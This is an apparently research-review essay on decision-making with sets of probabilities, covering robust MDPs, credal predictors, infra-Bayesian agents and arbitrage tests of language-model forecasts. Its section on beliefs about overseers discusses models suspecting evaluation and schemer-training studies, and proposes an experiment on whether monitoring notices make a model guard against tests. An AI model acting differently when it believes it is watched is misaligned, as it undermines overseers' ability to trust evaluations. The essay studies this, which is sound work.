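Engineers often know that uncertainties are linked. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) describes a Mars rover that receives commands through two unreliable satellite channels. Its chance of receiving a command depends on the unknown reliability of each channel and on known coefficients determined by the rover's position. The usual method estimates a separate interval for each transition probability, without accounting for the links between them. Schnitzer and colleagues work out which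 channel reliabilities are consistent with all the intervals at once.

Suppose the data put one channel's reliability between 0.7 and 0.9 and the other's between 0.5 and 0.7. At a position that depends equally on both, the rover's success rate must be between 0.6 and 0.8, even if the rover has never been there, whereas the usual method would then allow anything from 0 to 1. The resulting set is not rectangular, so finding the best policy for it is NP-hard in general. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enclose it in larger sets, including rectangular ones, for which the best policy is easier to find. These larger sets preserve the performance guarantee but lose some information about how the transitions are linked.

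Wang and Si (2026), in *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs*, avoid the computational problem by judging policies on their average reward per step over an infinite horizon. They assume that the same model from the set applies at every step. They prove that if a learning algorithm's average regret per step shrinks to zero under every model in the set, it also achieves the best possible worst-case average reward, whatever the shape of the set. One wrong turn at the junction, for instance, makes no difference to the long-run average.

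This requires the agent to be able to recover from its mistakes. In Wang and Si's counterexample, the agent passes the junction only once and then stays in whichever room it reaches. Every policy then has a long-run regret of at least 1/2 per step under one of the two models. Wang and Si therefore assume, roughly, that under every model the agent can find its way back to any state that matters in the long run.

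Learning algorithms also have to keep exploring, so their total shortfall from the guaranteed average can grow without limit even as the shortfall per step vanishes. To prevent this, Wang and Si designed an agent that follows the best policy for the worst-case model while statistically testing whether the data fit that model. If the test rejects the model, the agent switches to an ordinary learning algorithm for the rest of the current stage. Later stages are longer and use stricter tests, so false alarms become rarer and the total expected shortfall never exceeds a fixed amount. Like likelihood updating, the test compares models by how well they predicted the data, but the agent uses the result only to decide when it can stop being cautious. The agent also follows a rule fixed at the start and never recomputes its worst case, so it has no opportunity to reverse its plan.

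Most other work on non-rectangular sets concerns computation. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that the operators behind the usual step-by-step methods do not exist for such sets. Wang and Si describe two alternatives. Some methods search for good policies using gradients, which sometimes takes a lot of computation, and others restrict the set to a family whose worst case is easier to find. According to *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026), research on how much data robust learners need still deals mainly with rectangular sets.

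### Predictors that output credal sets

A credal predictor is a machine-learning model that gives a set of distributions over the possible labels for each input. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) starts with a trained network, shifts the scores it gives to the labels, and keeps every shift under which the training data remain sufficiently probable compared with the best fit. This cutoff resembles the threshold in Kovach's partial Bayesian updating, and making it stricter produces a smaller set inside the old one. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) describes another approach, which trains several networks from different random starting points and builds a credal set from their predictions. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) extends credal learning to training data with imprecise labels.

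Credal Bayesian deep learning comes closest to measure-by-measure updating. It starts with several priors and several models of the data, and applies Bayes' rule to each combination. But it does this during training, before the system makes any choices that it might later reverse.

Some predictors use their sets to make decisions. The system in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (2025) uses its set to decide whether to return several labels or abstain, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) builds a set for each input as a basis for choosing under ambiguity. In both papers, the system makes one decision per input and does not act again after receiving more evidence about the same case.

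A naive maxmin agent that relied on a credal predictor could lose money for certain. Suppose the predictor has data on 90 past cases, 45 with each value of X, and Y was 1 in exactly two-thirds of each group. It keeps every probability under which the data are at least 15% as likely as under the best-fitting probability. Before it receives X for a new case, it uses all 90 cases, and its range for Y = 1 is 0.57 to 0.76. Once it receives X, it uses only the 45 matching cases, and its range widens to between 0.52 and 0.79 whichever value X has. The agent would buy a $1 ticket on Y = 1 for $0.56 and later sell it for $0.53, losing $0.03 either way.

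In this example, the range widens because the predictor divides its data into smaller groups, not because it conditions a fixed set of distributions. The loss is already much smaller than in the original ticket problem, and larger samples would reduce it further. A designer using such a predictor for a series of decisions would still have to check that its sets for different amounts of evidence are consistent with each other.

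Mathematicians have begun to study repeated updates of credal sets. Caprio and colleagues give conditions under which every initial set converges to the same final set when an agent repeatedly applies a set of possible transition rules. They also show that Bayesian updating need not bring sets closer together, even if every likelihood is positive. They study how the agent's beliefs change, but do not model its choices.

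### The infra-Bayesian experiments

Aryal and colleagues built a small reinforcement learning agent that uses the infra-Bayesian update, in which each distribution has a constant for the value of outcomes that did not happen. When there is reason to assign probabilities to hypotheses, the agent averages them as a Bayesian would. Otherwise, it keeps them separate and judges each policy by the hypothesis under which that policy does worst. At each step, it compares a finite list of policies, picks the one with the highest worst-case value, acts, and updates. With only one distribution and no separate hypotheses, it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in all four environments tested.

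In one experiment, the agent chooses between two slot-machine arms that each pay 1 or nothing. The first pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process, possibly a hostile one, picks new probabilities within these ranges before every pull. The agent always chooses the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4, even if the first arm has paid better for a long time. Aryal and colleagues intended this, because past payments don't reveal which probabilities a hostile process will pick next.

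The infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most 0.3 per pull compared with the better arm, whereas an agent that always chose the first arm could lose 0.5. But the comparison is not very demanding, because each Bayesian agent in this experiment was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen the second arm.

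The agent does learn in another experiment, the trap bandit. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In a "safe" world, these are the only payoffs. In a "risky" world, the better-paying arm is also a trap that occasionally loses 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to which arm pays better but not to whether the world is risky, while the Bayesian agents need a prior for both. A "greedy" agent always picks the arm with the highest expected reward.

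| Risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent suffered far more catastrophes than the infra-Bayesian agent when the prior was badly wrong. With a correct prior, the Bayesian agent did equally well in mostly risky worlds and much better in mostly safe ones. Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs, hardly helped when the prior was wrong, with a median regret of 595.2.

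The regret figures are consistent with 100 pulls per run and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the trap. If so, each pull of the trap adds 9.6 to regret on average, so in risky worlds the infra-Bayesian agent typically tried the trap once and then avoided it. The Bayesian with the wrong prior kept pulling until it suffered a catastrophe, which happens within 100 pulls about 63% of the time. In safe worlds, each pull of the worse arm adds 0.4 to regret, so the infra-Bayesian agent's regret of 39.6 means it typically chose the worse arm 99 times out of 100. It had worked out which arm gave the higher reward but avoided that arm because it might be a trap.

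With the same figures, a Bayesian that knew which arm gave more reward would avoid that arm if it assigned a probability above 4% to the world being risky. A Bayesian that started with even odds would therefore have been cautious too. The experiment shows that maxmin protects an agent whose designer might otherwise have chosen a badly wrong prior, but not that an agent needs a set of probabilities to be safe here. When the danger is rare, an agent protected this way gives up a lot of reward.

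The experiments also provide little evidence about exploitation through sequences of choices. The problems are stateless, so the agent faces the same options at every step and its earlier choices don't change what they are worth. It never buys something, sees a signal, and then decides whether to sell. Aryal and colleagues also tested Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to the policy it expects the agent to follow. The agent chose the best policy at every level of predictor accuracy, but it knew the whole set-up and had nothing to learn. All the learning agents used for comparison were Bayesian. Comparison with a maxmin agent that updated measure by measure would have shown whether the constants make a difference or the caution comes from maxmin alone. Aryal and colleagues say that extending their agent includes handling decisions with several steps, and that some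 of the work needed for extensions is already under way.

### Guarantees over many rounds

A theory already exists for problems with several steps. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study an agent that plays many rounds without knowing which of several models is true. Each model gives a convex set of outcome distributions for every action. Nature can choose a different distribution from the true model's set in each round, including in response to the agent's earlier actions. One of their examples is a system that manages investments while other traders learn from its behaviour and try to profit at its expense. An earlier paper, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), gives an algorithm and regret bounds for repeated choices of this kind. In Appel and Kosoy's framework, an "action" can also be a complete policy for an episode of several steps.

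Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the highest expected reward that the agent could have guaranteed if it had known the true model. For episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions per state and T episodes, they prove that an algorithm exists whose total regret grows no faster than

H × √(S³ × A × T)

apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per episode therefore falls by a factor of ten when there are 100 times as many episodes. Under the best earlier bound, this took 1,000 times as many.

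Such a guarantee could protect an agent from repeated exploitation in the ticket problem. Suppose each episode consists of the $0.60 offer, the signal X and the $0.10 offer. A naive maxmin agent would lose $0.50 in every episode. The highest expected gain an agent can guarantee is $0.07, by buying the ticket and keeping it. Over many episodes, an agent with low regret in Appel and Kosoy's sense would come close to this average or exceed it, however the bettor varied the relation between X and Y.

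However, the formula above applies to models in which nature can make a new choice at every step within an episode. Such models are rectangular, so in the ticket problem they would guarantee only $0. The $0.07 guarantee requires the more general framework, which assigns a set of outcomes to each complete policy. The agent must choose its policy at the start of each episode and stick to it, so the theory assumes resolute choice and does not explain how an agent could achieve it. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also too slow for practical use, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret that grows only with the square root of the number of episodes.

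## Language-model agents over long interactions

Unlike the systems described so far, a deployed language model has no stored set of probabilities that anyone can inspect. It computes one distribution over the next piece of text, and a user who asks it for a forecast usually gets a single number. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes one research exception, which attaches several small trained add-ons to one frozen model and builds a credal set from their answers. The system commits to an answer only if no distribution in the set could favour another. It handles one question at a time, so it makes no plan that it could later reverse.

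### What would count as evidence

An ordinary language model might still act as though it held a set. An experimenter who wanted to show this would need three results:

- The model's choices fit a set of probabilities better than they fit one probability with some random error.
- Its choices change after new evidence in the way that measure-by-measure updating predicts.
- Its plans reverse in a way that someone can trade on.

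Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) studied people in *Ever since Ellsberg*, but their method is a template for comparing a set of probabilities with a single probability. They tested how closely each person's choices fitted expected utility when the odds were known and when they were unknown. People were equally consistent in both cases, but their choices left more for rival theories to explain when the odds were unknown. The choices with known odds show how much of the misfit with expected utility is ordinary error.

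Separating error from ambiguity aversion is difficult, however. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) analysed choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet using a statistical model in which one parameter measures how reliably an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. According to *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, GPT-4o's gambles came from a pool of 30, eight of which specified the exact contents of the urns. Helzner warns that the statistical model has the wrong form to detect ambiguity aversion because it assumes a single probability distribution. A maxmin model would require smoothing the minimum, and the effect of the smoothing would be hard to distinguish from that of random error.

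Asking the model for its probabilities does not solve this problem, because its choices may not follow them. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, showed models irrelevant images before they chose between a safe and a risky asset. Positive images made the models choose the risky asset 16.8 percentage points more often but hardly changed their stated probabilities, which stayed close to the Bayesian ones. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) tests separately whether a model's actions match its stated beliefs and whether those beliefs are coherent, since an agent can act on its stated beliefs even when they violate the laws of probability.

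### Bayesians that misread their signals

An agent can also appear to update wrongly because it has an unusual view of where its evidence comes from. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, restate the standard result that an expected-utility agent is dynamically consistent if and only if it updates by Bayes' rule. In their version, the agent applies the rule to its own view of how the signals arise. This view is unique but may be wrong.

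Suppose a claim has a probability of 0.5. An honest source says "yes" 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The agent thinks there is an even chance that the source is instead a salesman who always says "yes". Its probability for the claim therefore rises only to 0.6 after a "yes" and falls to 0.2 after a "no". If the source is honest, the two answers are equally common, and the agent's later probability averages 0.4 rather than 0.5. A researcher who knew the source was honest would conclude that the agent was not Bayesian.

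Yet no one can guarantee a profit by trading with this agent. It would pay up to $0.50 for a ticket on the claim, and after a "yes" it would not sell for less than $0.60. A naive maxmin agent lowers its price after every possible signal in the ticket problem, but a Bayesian cannot do this, even if it misunderstands the signals. An experimenter who sees the price fall after every possible signal can therefore rule out a misread signal as the explanation. The average change in belief does not show whether the price falls after every signal.

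Most of the evidence on language models concerns their beliefs about the environment, such as the contents of an urn or the return on a stock. There is less evidence on their beliefs about users, and very little on their beliefs about overseers that is relevant to sets of probabilities.

### The environment: choices with unknown odds

Some language models strongly prefer known odds. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between a bet with a known 50% chance of winning and a bet with the same prize but an unknown chance. They describe the models' aversion to the unknown bet as nearly complete. Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely when all the odds were given. Steering its internal activity towards sadness weakened its preference for the known bet, while prompting it to simulate sadness made the preference slightly stronger.

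A maxmin agent with a wide set of probabilities would choose the known bet too, but so would an agent that gave the unknown bet a single probability just below 1/2. To rule out the second explanation, an experimenter would have to show that the model avoids the unknown urn whichever colour wins. Another test is to lower the known chance to 40%, then 30% and so on. An agent whose range for the unknown bet starts at 0 would still take the known bet, whereas one with a single probability near 1/2 would switch. Even then, the model might be imitating the many texts that discuss Ellsberg's urns. The experiment also uses one-off choices with no later signal, so it cannot show how the model updates.

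Language models can be inconsistent even when they know all the odds. *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one*, posted on the forum LessWrong, reports an experiment with 25,920 calls to Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. The models tended to choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one. For instance, a model might recommend pursuing a sales lead with an 80% chance of a $300 job before one with a 20% chance of a $1,400 job, but set a higher price on the second lead in another session.

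If a model traded on these answers, someone could sell it the riskier lead at the higher price, swap the safer lead for the riskier one, and buy the safer lead back at the lower price. The model would be certain to lose the difference between the two prices. This sequence of choices exploits the model, but it does not require a set of probabilities, because the odds are known.

### The environment: arbitrage on forecasts

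Several researchers have treated a model's forecasts as prices and calculated what a bettor could gain from them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) used arbitrage to measure inconsistency and to correct it. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about a stock's next-day return, for 100 stock-date pairs. They divided the possible returns into four bands and asked, in separate sessions, about each of the 14 events made up of one, two or three bands. They computed the largest profit an arbitrageur could guarantee per dollar staked.

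The average profit ranged from about $0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to $0.20 for Mistral Small 3.2. In one unusually incoherent response, GPT-OSS-120B assigned probabilities of 0.400 and 0.383 to two neighbouring bands but 0.817 to the two combined. An arbitrageur could buy tickets on the separate bands for a total of about $0.78 and sell a ticket on the combination for about $0.82.

An agent that quoted the lowest probability in its credal set could give these answers. The lowest probability that either of two exclusive events happens is at least the sum of their separate lowest probabilities, and can be more. But such an agent would err in only one direction. For example, its probabilities for an event and its complement would never add up to more than 1. Andrews and Sarkar's measure counts errors in both directions, so it cannot distinguish this pattern from ordinary incoherence.

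Their other results suggest ordinary incoherence. Profits rose when the person asking mentioned that they had drunk coffee or that their phone battery was at 70%, and some irrelevant remarks increased profits about tenfold. Such remarks give the model no reason to widen its range of probabilities for a stock return. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in one query removed nearly all the profit. Random error is not the main cause, because 95% of this model's answers were identical in all five repetitions.

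Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference between asking questions separately and together. They tested three models on forecasts about politics, technology and other subjects. When they asked related questions in separate chats, the models' answers allowed a guaranteed profit in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and probability law. When they asked the questions in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

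One possible cause is how language models learn. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proves that even a model that predicted its training text perfectly would be incoherent across contexts. In that text, the language or format of a question is evidence of who wrote it and what they probably believed. When the model is used, the person asking can choose the language or format freely, so the choice no longer provides that evidence, but the model's answer still depends on it.

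An agent is therefore most vulnerable to exploitation when its work is split across sessions. If it buys a ticket in one session and considers an offer for it in another, its two valuations may be inconsistent. The same could happen within a long task if the agent replaces its history with a summary and forms a new opinion from the summary. It would then resemble the agent in Yanç's example, which rebuilds its range of probabilities after each signal and so abandons its plan. A trader could profit from either kind of agent, but the cause would be poor memory, which could affect an agent with a single probability just as easily as one with a set.

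### The environment: do updates average out?

A Bayesian agent's current probability for an event equals the expected value of its future probability. This is called the martingale property. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tested it by having models continue sequences of data and comparing the results with those of a Bayesian reference model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *From Drift to Coherence* that the models failed this test in these controlled settings.

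Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing it five independently drawn answers at the start removed most of the drift. The model received no outside evidence between answers, so measure-by-measure updating would have left its probabilities unchanged.

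*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change as it reasons. Another model rated the beliefs from 0 to 1. The score is the estimated increase in the change for each unit increase in the starting belief, and a Bayesian would score zero. With chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model writes out its steps, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, so the models' beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The score averaged 0.037 per step on forecasting questions, 0.086 on decisions about academic papers and 0.103 on questions of value.

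Dilation in a maxmin agent would make the score negative rather than positive. If the lowest probability of a claim falls to 0 after every signal, it falls furthest when it starts highest, giving a score of −1. Random error in rating the starting belief would also push the score below zero. A better explanation for the positive scores is that the models treat their own arguments as new evidence, which is a kind of misread signal. This comparison is only suggestive, because the scores measure expressed beliefs rather than prices, and if an agent reports the middle of its probability range, its answers may not show that the range has widened. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, the score was negative in 12 of 18 set-ups, but none of those results was statistically significant.

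Filbry and colleagues tested updating more directly. In one task, models had to identify a fictional class of protein from a series of experiments, and the prompt gave them the prior and the exact probability of each result. Without reasoning, every model soon diverged from the Bayesian answer. With reasoning, recent models came very close to it, and Gemma 4 31B identified the protein as well as an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments. When the probabilities were too complex to calculate by hand, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the results of simulations it had not run. Once it could execute code, it ran the simulations and matched the ideal Bayesian.

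Reasoning models can therefore update a single distribution well when they know how the evidence relates to the hypotheses. The agent in the ticket problem does not know this, so the results do not show how these models would behave there. However, the results make it less likely that a failure there would be caused by bad arithmetic.

### Beliefs about the user

Models are worse at updating their beliefs about people. He and colleagues cite work by Linlu Qiu and others in which models, over several rounds, did not update their beliefs about a user's preferences as a Bayesian would. *HugAgent* (2025) tests how well models infer a person's beliefs and predict how they will change. More context about the person tended to help models infer current beliefs, by up to 5.2 percentage points, though no single comparison was significant after correction. It did little to help them predict changes,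 and in two of the domains it made them more confident in wrong predictions. This is closer to overconfidence than to dilation, which would make an agent less definite as it got more context.

A long conversation can also change what a model says about other subjects. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, questioned models before and after various tasks. In some tasks, another model debated with them or tried to persuade them for up to ten rounds, as a user might. In others, they read long texts or did research on the web. The table gives the percentage of stated beliefs that changed. The questions covered safety and moral dilemmas for the debate and persuasion tasks, and politics for the reading and research tasks.

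| Model | Debate | Persuasion | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 24.4 | 6.7 | 5.3 |

Geng and colleagues also tested behaviour, using tasks in which each available action implied a position. After persuasion, GPT-5 changed its action in 43.3% of cases. Stated beliefs shifted early in the conversation, while changes in behaviour kept growing as it went on.

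Changing one's mind after hearing new arguments is not irrational in itself, but a good reasoner would allow for the fact that a persuader picks arguments for one side. Noor and Yang describe a similar situation, in which a dishonest sender reports the favourable signal whether or not it is true. A listener who trusts the sender completely becomes more convinced with each report. If a model's prices followed its stated beliefs, a persuader could buy a ticket on a claim from it, argue for the claim, and sell the ticket back for more. The persuader would often profit, though not with certainty, and could do the same to a credulous agent with a single probability.

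A model can also lose track of its own commitments during a conversation. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) has a model secretly pick an item and answer yes-or-no questions about it, and tracks whether its internal choice drifts to a different item even while its answers remain consistent with each other. A user who saw only the answers would not notice the change. Such drift could make an agent abandon a plan without any change in its evidence.

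### Beliefs about the overseer

Research on overseers has mostly studied whether models suspect they are being tested. *Trilemma* (2026) ran seven open-weight models in simulations with five agents each. Of the 350 agents, 90 voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated, and 71 of those ran on two DeepSeek models. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) reports that its trained models considered a test more likely when a cue indicated they were being watched.

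A single probability can account for this. If monitoring is more common in tests than in ordinary use, a cue about monitoring is evidence of a test, and a Bayesian would respond to it in the same way. The usual measurements also wouldn't detect a set of probabilities if the model had one. *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, has a judge rate a model's awareness of being tested from 1 to 7. A middling score could mean that the model thinks a test is about as likely as not, or that it has no idea how likely a test is.

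To look for dilation, researchers would have to tell the model how often its sessions are tests but not how monitoring relates to testing. They would then announce in some sessions that monitoring is on and in others that it is off. At most one of the two announcements could make a Bayesian more suspicious of a test. A maxmin agent that updated measure by measure might start guarding against a test after either announcement, even if it had planned not to.

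### A user who changes behaviour

An agent that weights its hypotheses by their past success can draw the wrong conclusion about a user. Suppose, with hypothetical figures, that a well-meaning user cooperates on 95% of turns and a hostile one on 70%. Each cooperative turn multiplies the weight of the hypothesis that the user is hostile by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. After ten cooperative turns, that weight falls from 1 to about 0.05.

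Suppose the user asks for access to private files. Granting it is worth 1 if the user means well and −10 if the user is hostile, while refusing is worth 0. Refusing therefore has a weighted regret of 1, and granting access has a weighted regret of 10 times the hostile weight. An agent that minimises weighted regret refuses at first, but after eight cooperative turns the hostile weight is below 0.1 and the agent grants access. A hostile user who knows this can cooperate for eight turns and then ask for access.

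The agent would recover quickly if the user became openly uncooperative. Each uncooperative turn multiplies the hostile weight by 6 (0.30/0.05), so after ten cooperative turns, two uncooperative ones would put the hostile hypothesis ahead. After 100 cooperative turns, it would take 18. Counting only the last ten turns would reduce this to two. But none of this helps if the first hostile act does all the damage.

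Likelihood updating assumes a stable source, and this user is not one. A Bayesian who considered the same two hypotheses and started with even odds would also grant access after eight turns, so the problem is the list of hypotheses. The designer could add a third hypothesis, that the user is a patient attacker who cooperates on 95% of turns until there is something worth taking. But this hypothesis predicts the early turns exactly as well as the hypothesis that the user is well-meaning, so its weight never falls. The agent never grants access to anyone if that weight starts at 1, and eventually grants access to patient attackers too if it starts below 0.1. The designer has to decide from other evidence how common such attackers are, much as a Bayesian has to choose a prior.

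The agent could also limit what a user can gain by being patient, for example by asking for proof of identity before releasing valuable files. This would change the stakes regardless of how the agent updates.

### Putting the ticket problem to a language model

No published study appears to have tested a language model for dilation, or for the trading losses that can follow from it. The ticket problem would make a suitable experiment:

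1. Tell the model that a ticket pays $1 if Y = 1, that Y = 1 in two-thirds of cases, and that it will see a signal X, which is either 0 or 1. Say that nothing is known about how often each value of X appears or how X relates to Y.
2. Offer the ticket for $0.60.
3. Reveal X, with each value appearing in half of the runs.
4. Offer to buy the ticket back at a price chosen at random between $0.05 and $0.95.

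In the control condition, the model learns at the start that X is the toss of a fair coin and is unrelated to Y. Any agent that understands this should still value the ticket at $0.67 after the signal. The next table shows the lowest price at which each kind of agent would sell the ticket.

| Agent | Relation unknown | X known to be irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| One probability, treats X as irrelevant | $0.67 | $0.67 |
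| One probability, has its own view of X | Below $0.67 after one value of X at most | $0.67 |
| Naive maxmin, measure-by-measure updating | $0 | $0.67 |
| Minimax regret, equal weights | $0.50 | $0.67 |
| Minimax regret, likelihood weights | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| Maxmin, counts what would have happened otherwise | $1 | $0.67 |
| Prices drift down over time | Below $0.67 | Below $0.67 |

If the price fell after both values of X when the relation was unknown, but did not fall after either value in the control, neither a misread signal nor general drift could explain the result. If the model had also bought the ticket for $0.60 and then sold it for less whichever signal it saw, it would have made a sure loss.

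A low selling price might instead reflect pessimism about unfamiliar signals. To check, the experimenter could show X to fresh copies of the model that own nothing, and ask some what they would pay for a ticket and others what they would charge to issue one. Before the signal, both prices should be about $0.67. If the model's range of probabilities dilates from 0 to 1, the buying price should fall to $0 and the issuing price should rise to $1. Pessimism about the ticket would lower both. This check also works if the model judges each trade in isolation. A maxmin agent that did so would refuse to sell a ticket it owned, so it would not show a low selling price.

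Another control would use a signal that is informative in a known way. For example, if both values of X are equally likely, Y = 1 might have probability 0.90 after X = 1 and about 0.43 after X = 0. A model that failed here would simply be bad at updating. The experimenter should also run some trials in a single session and others where the model sees only a summary of its earlier purchase, to separate losses caused by its beliefs from losses caused by its memory.

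Repeating one prompt hundreds of times would add little if the answers hardly vary, as was the case for GPT-OSS-120B. Using many versions of the prompt, with different stories, numbers and orders of options, would be better and would also make it harder for the model to recognise a textbook puzzle. If the experimenter announced the resale offer at the start, a sophisticated maxmin agent would decline to buy the ticket, while a Bayesian would still buy it.

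The same design would work for each kind of belief. Y could be whether a shipment arrives on time, with X a code on the shipping form. Y could also be whether a user's account is genuine, with X the user's style of greeting, or whether the session is ordinary use or a test, with X a notice about monitoring.
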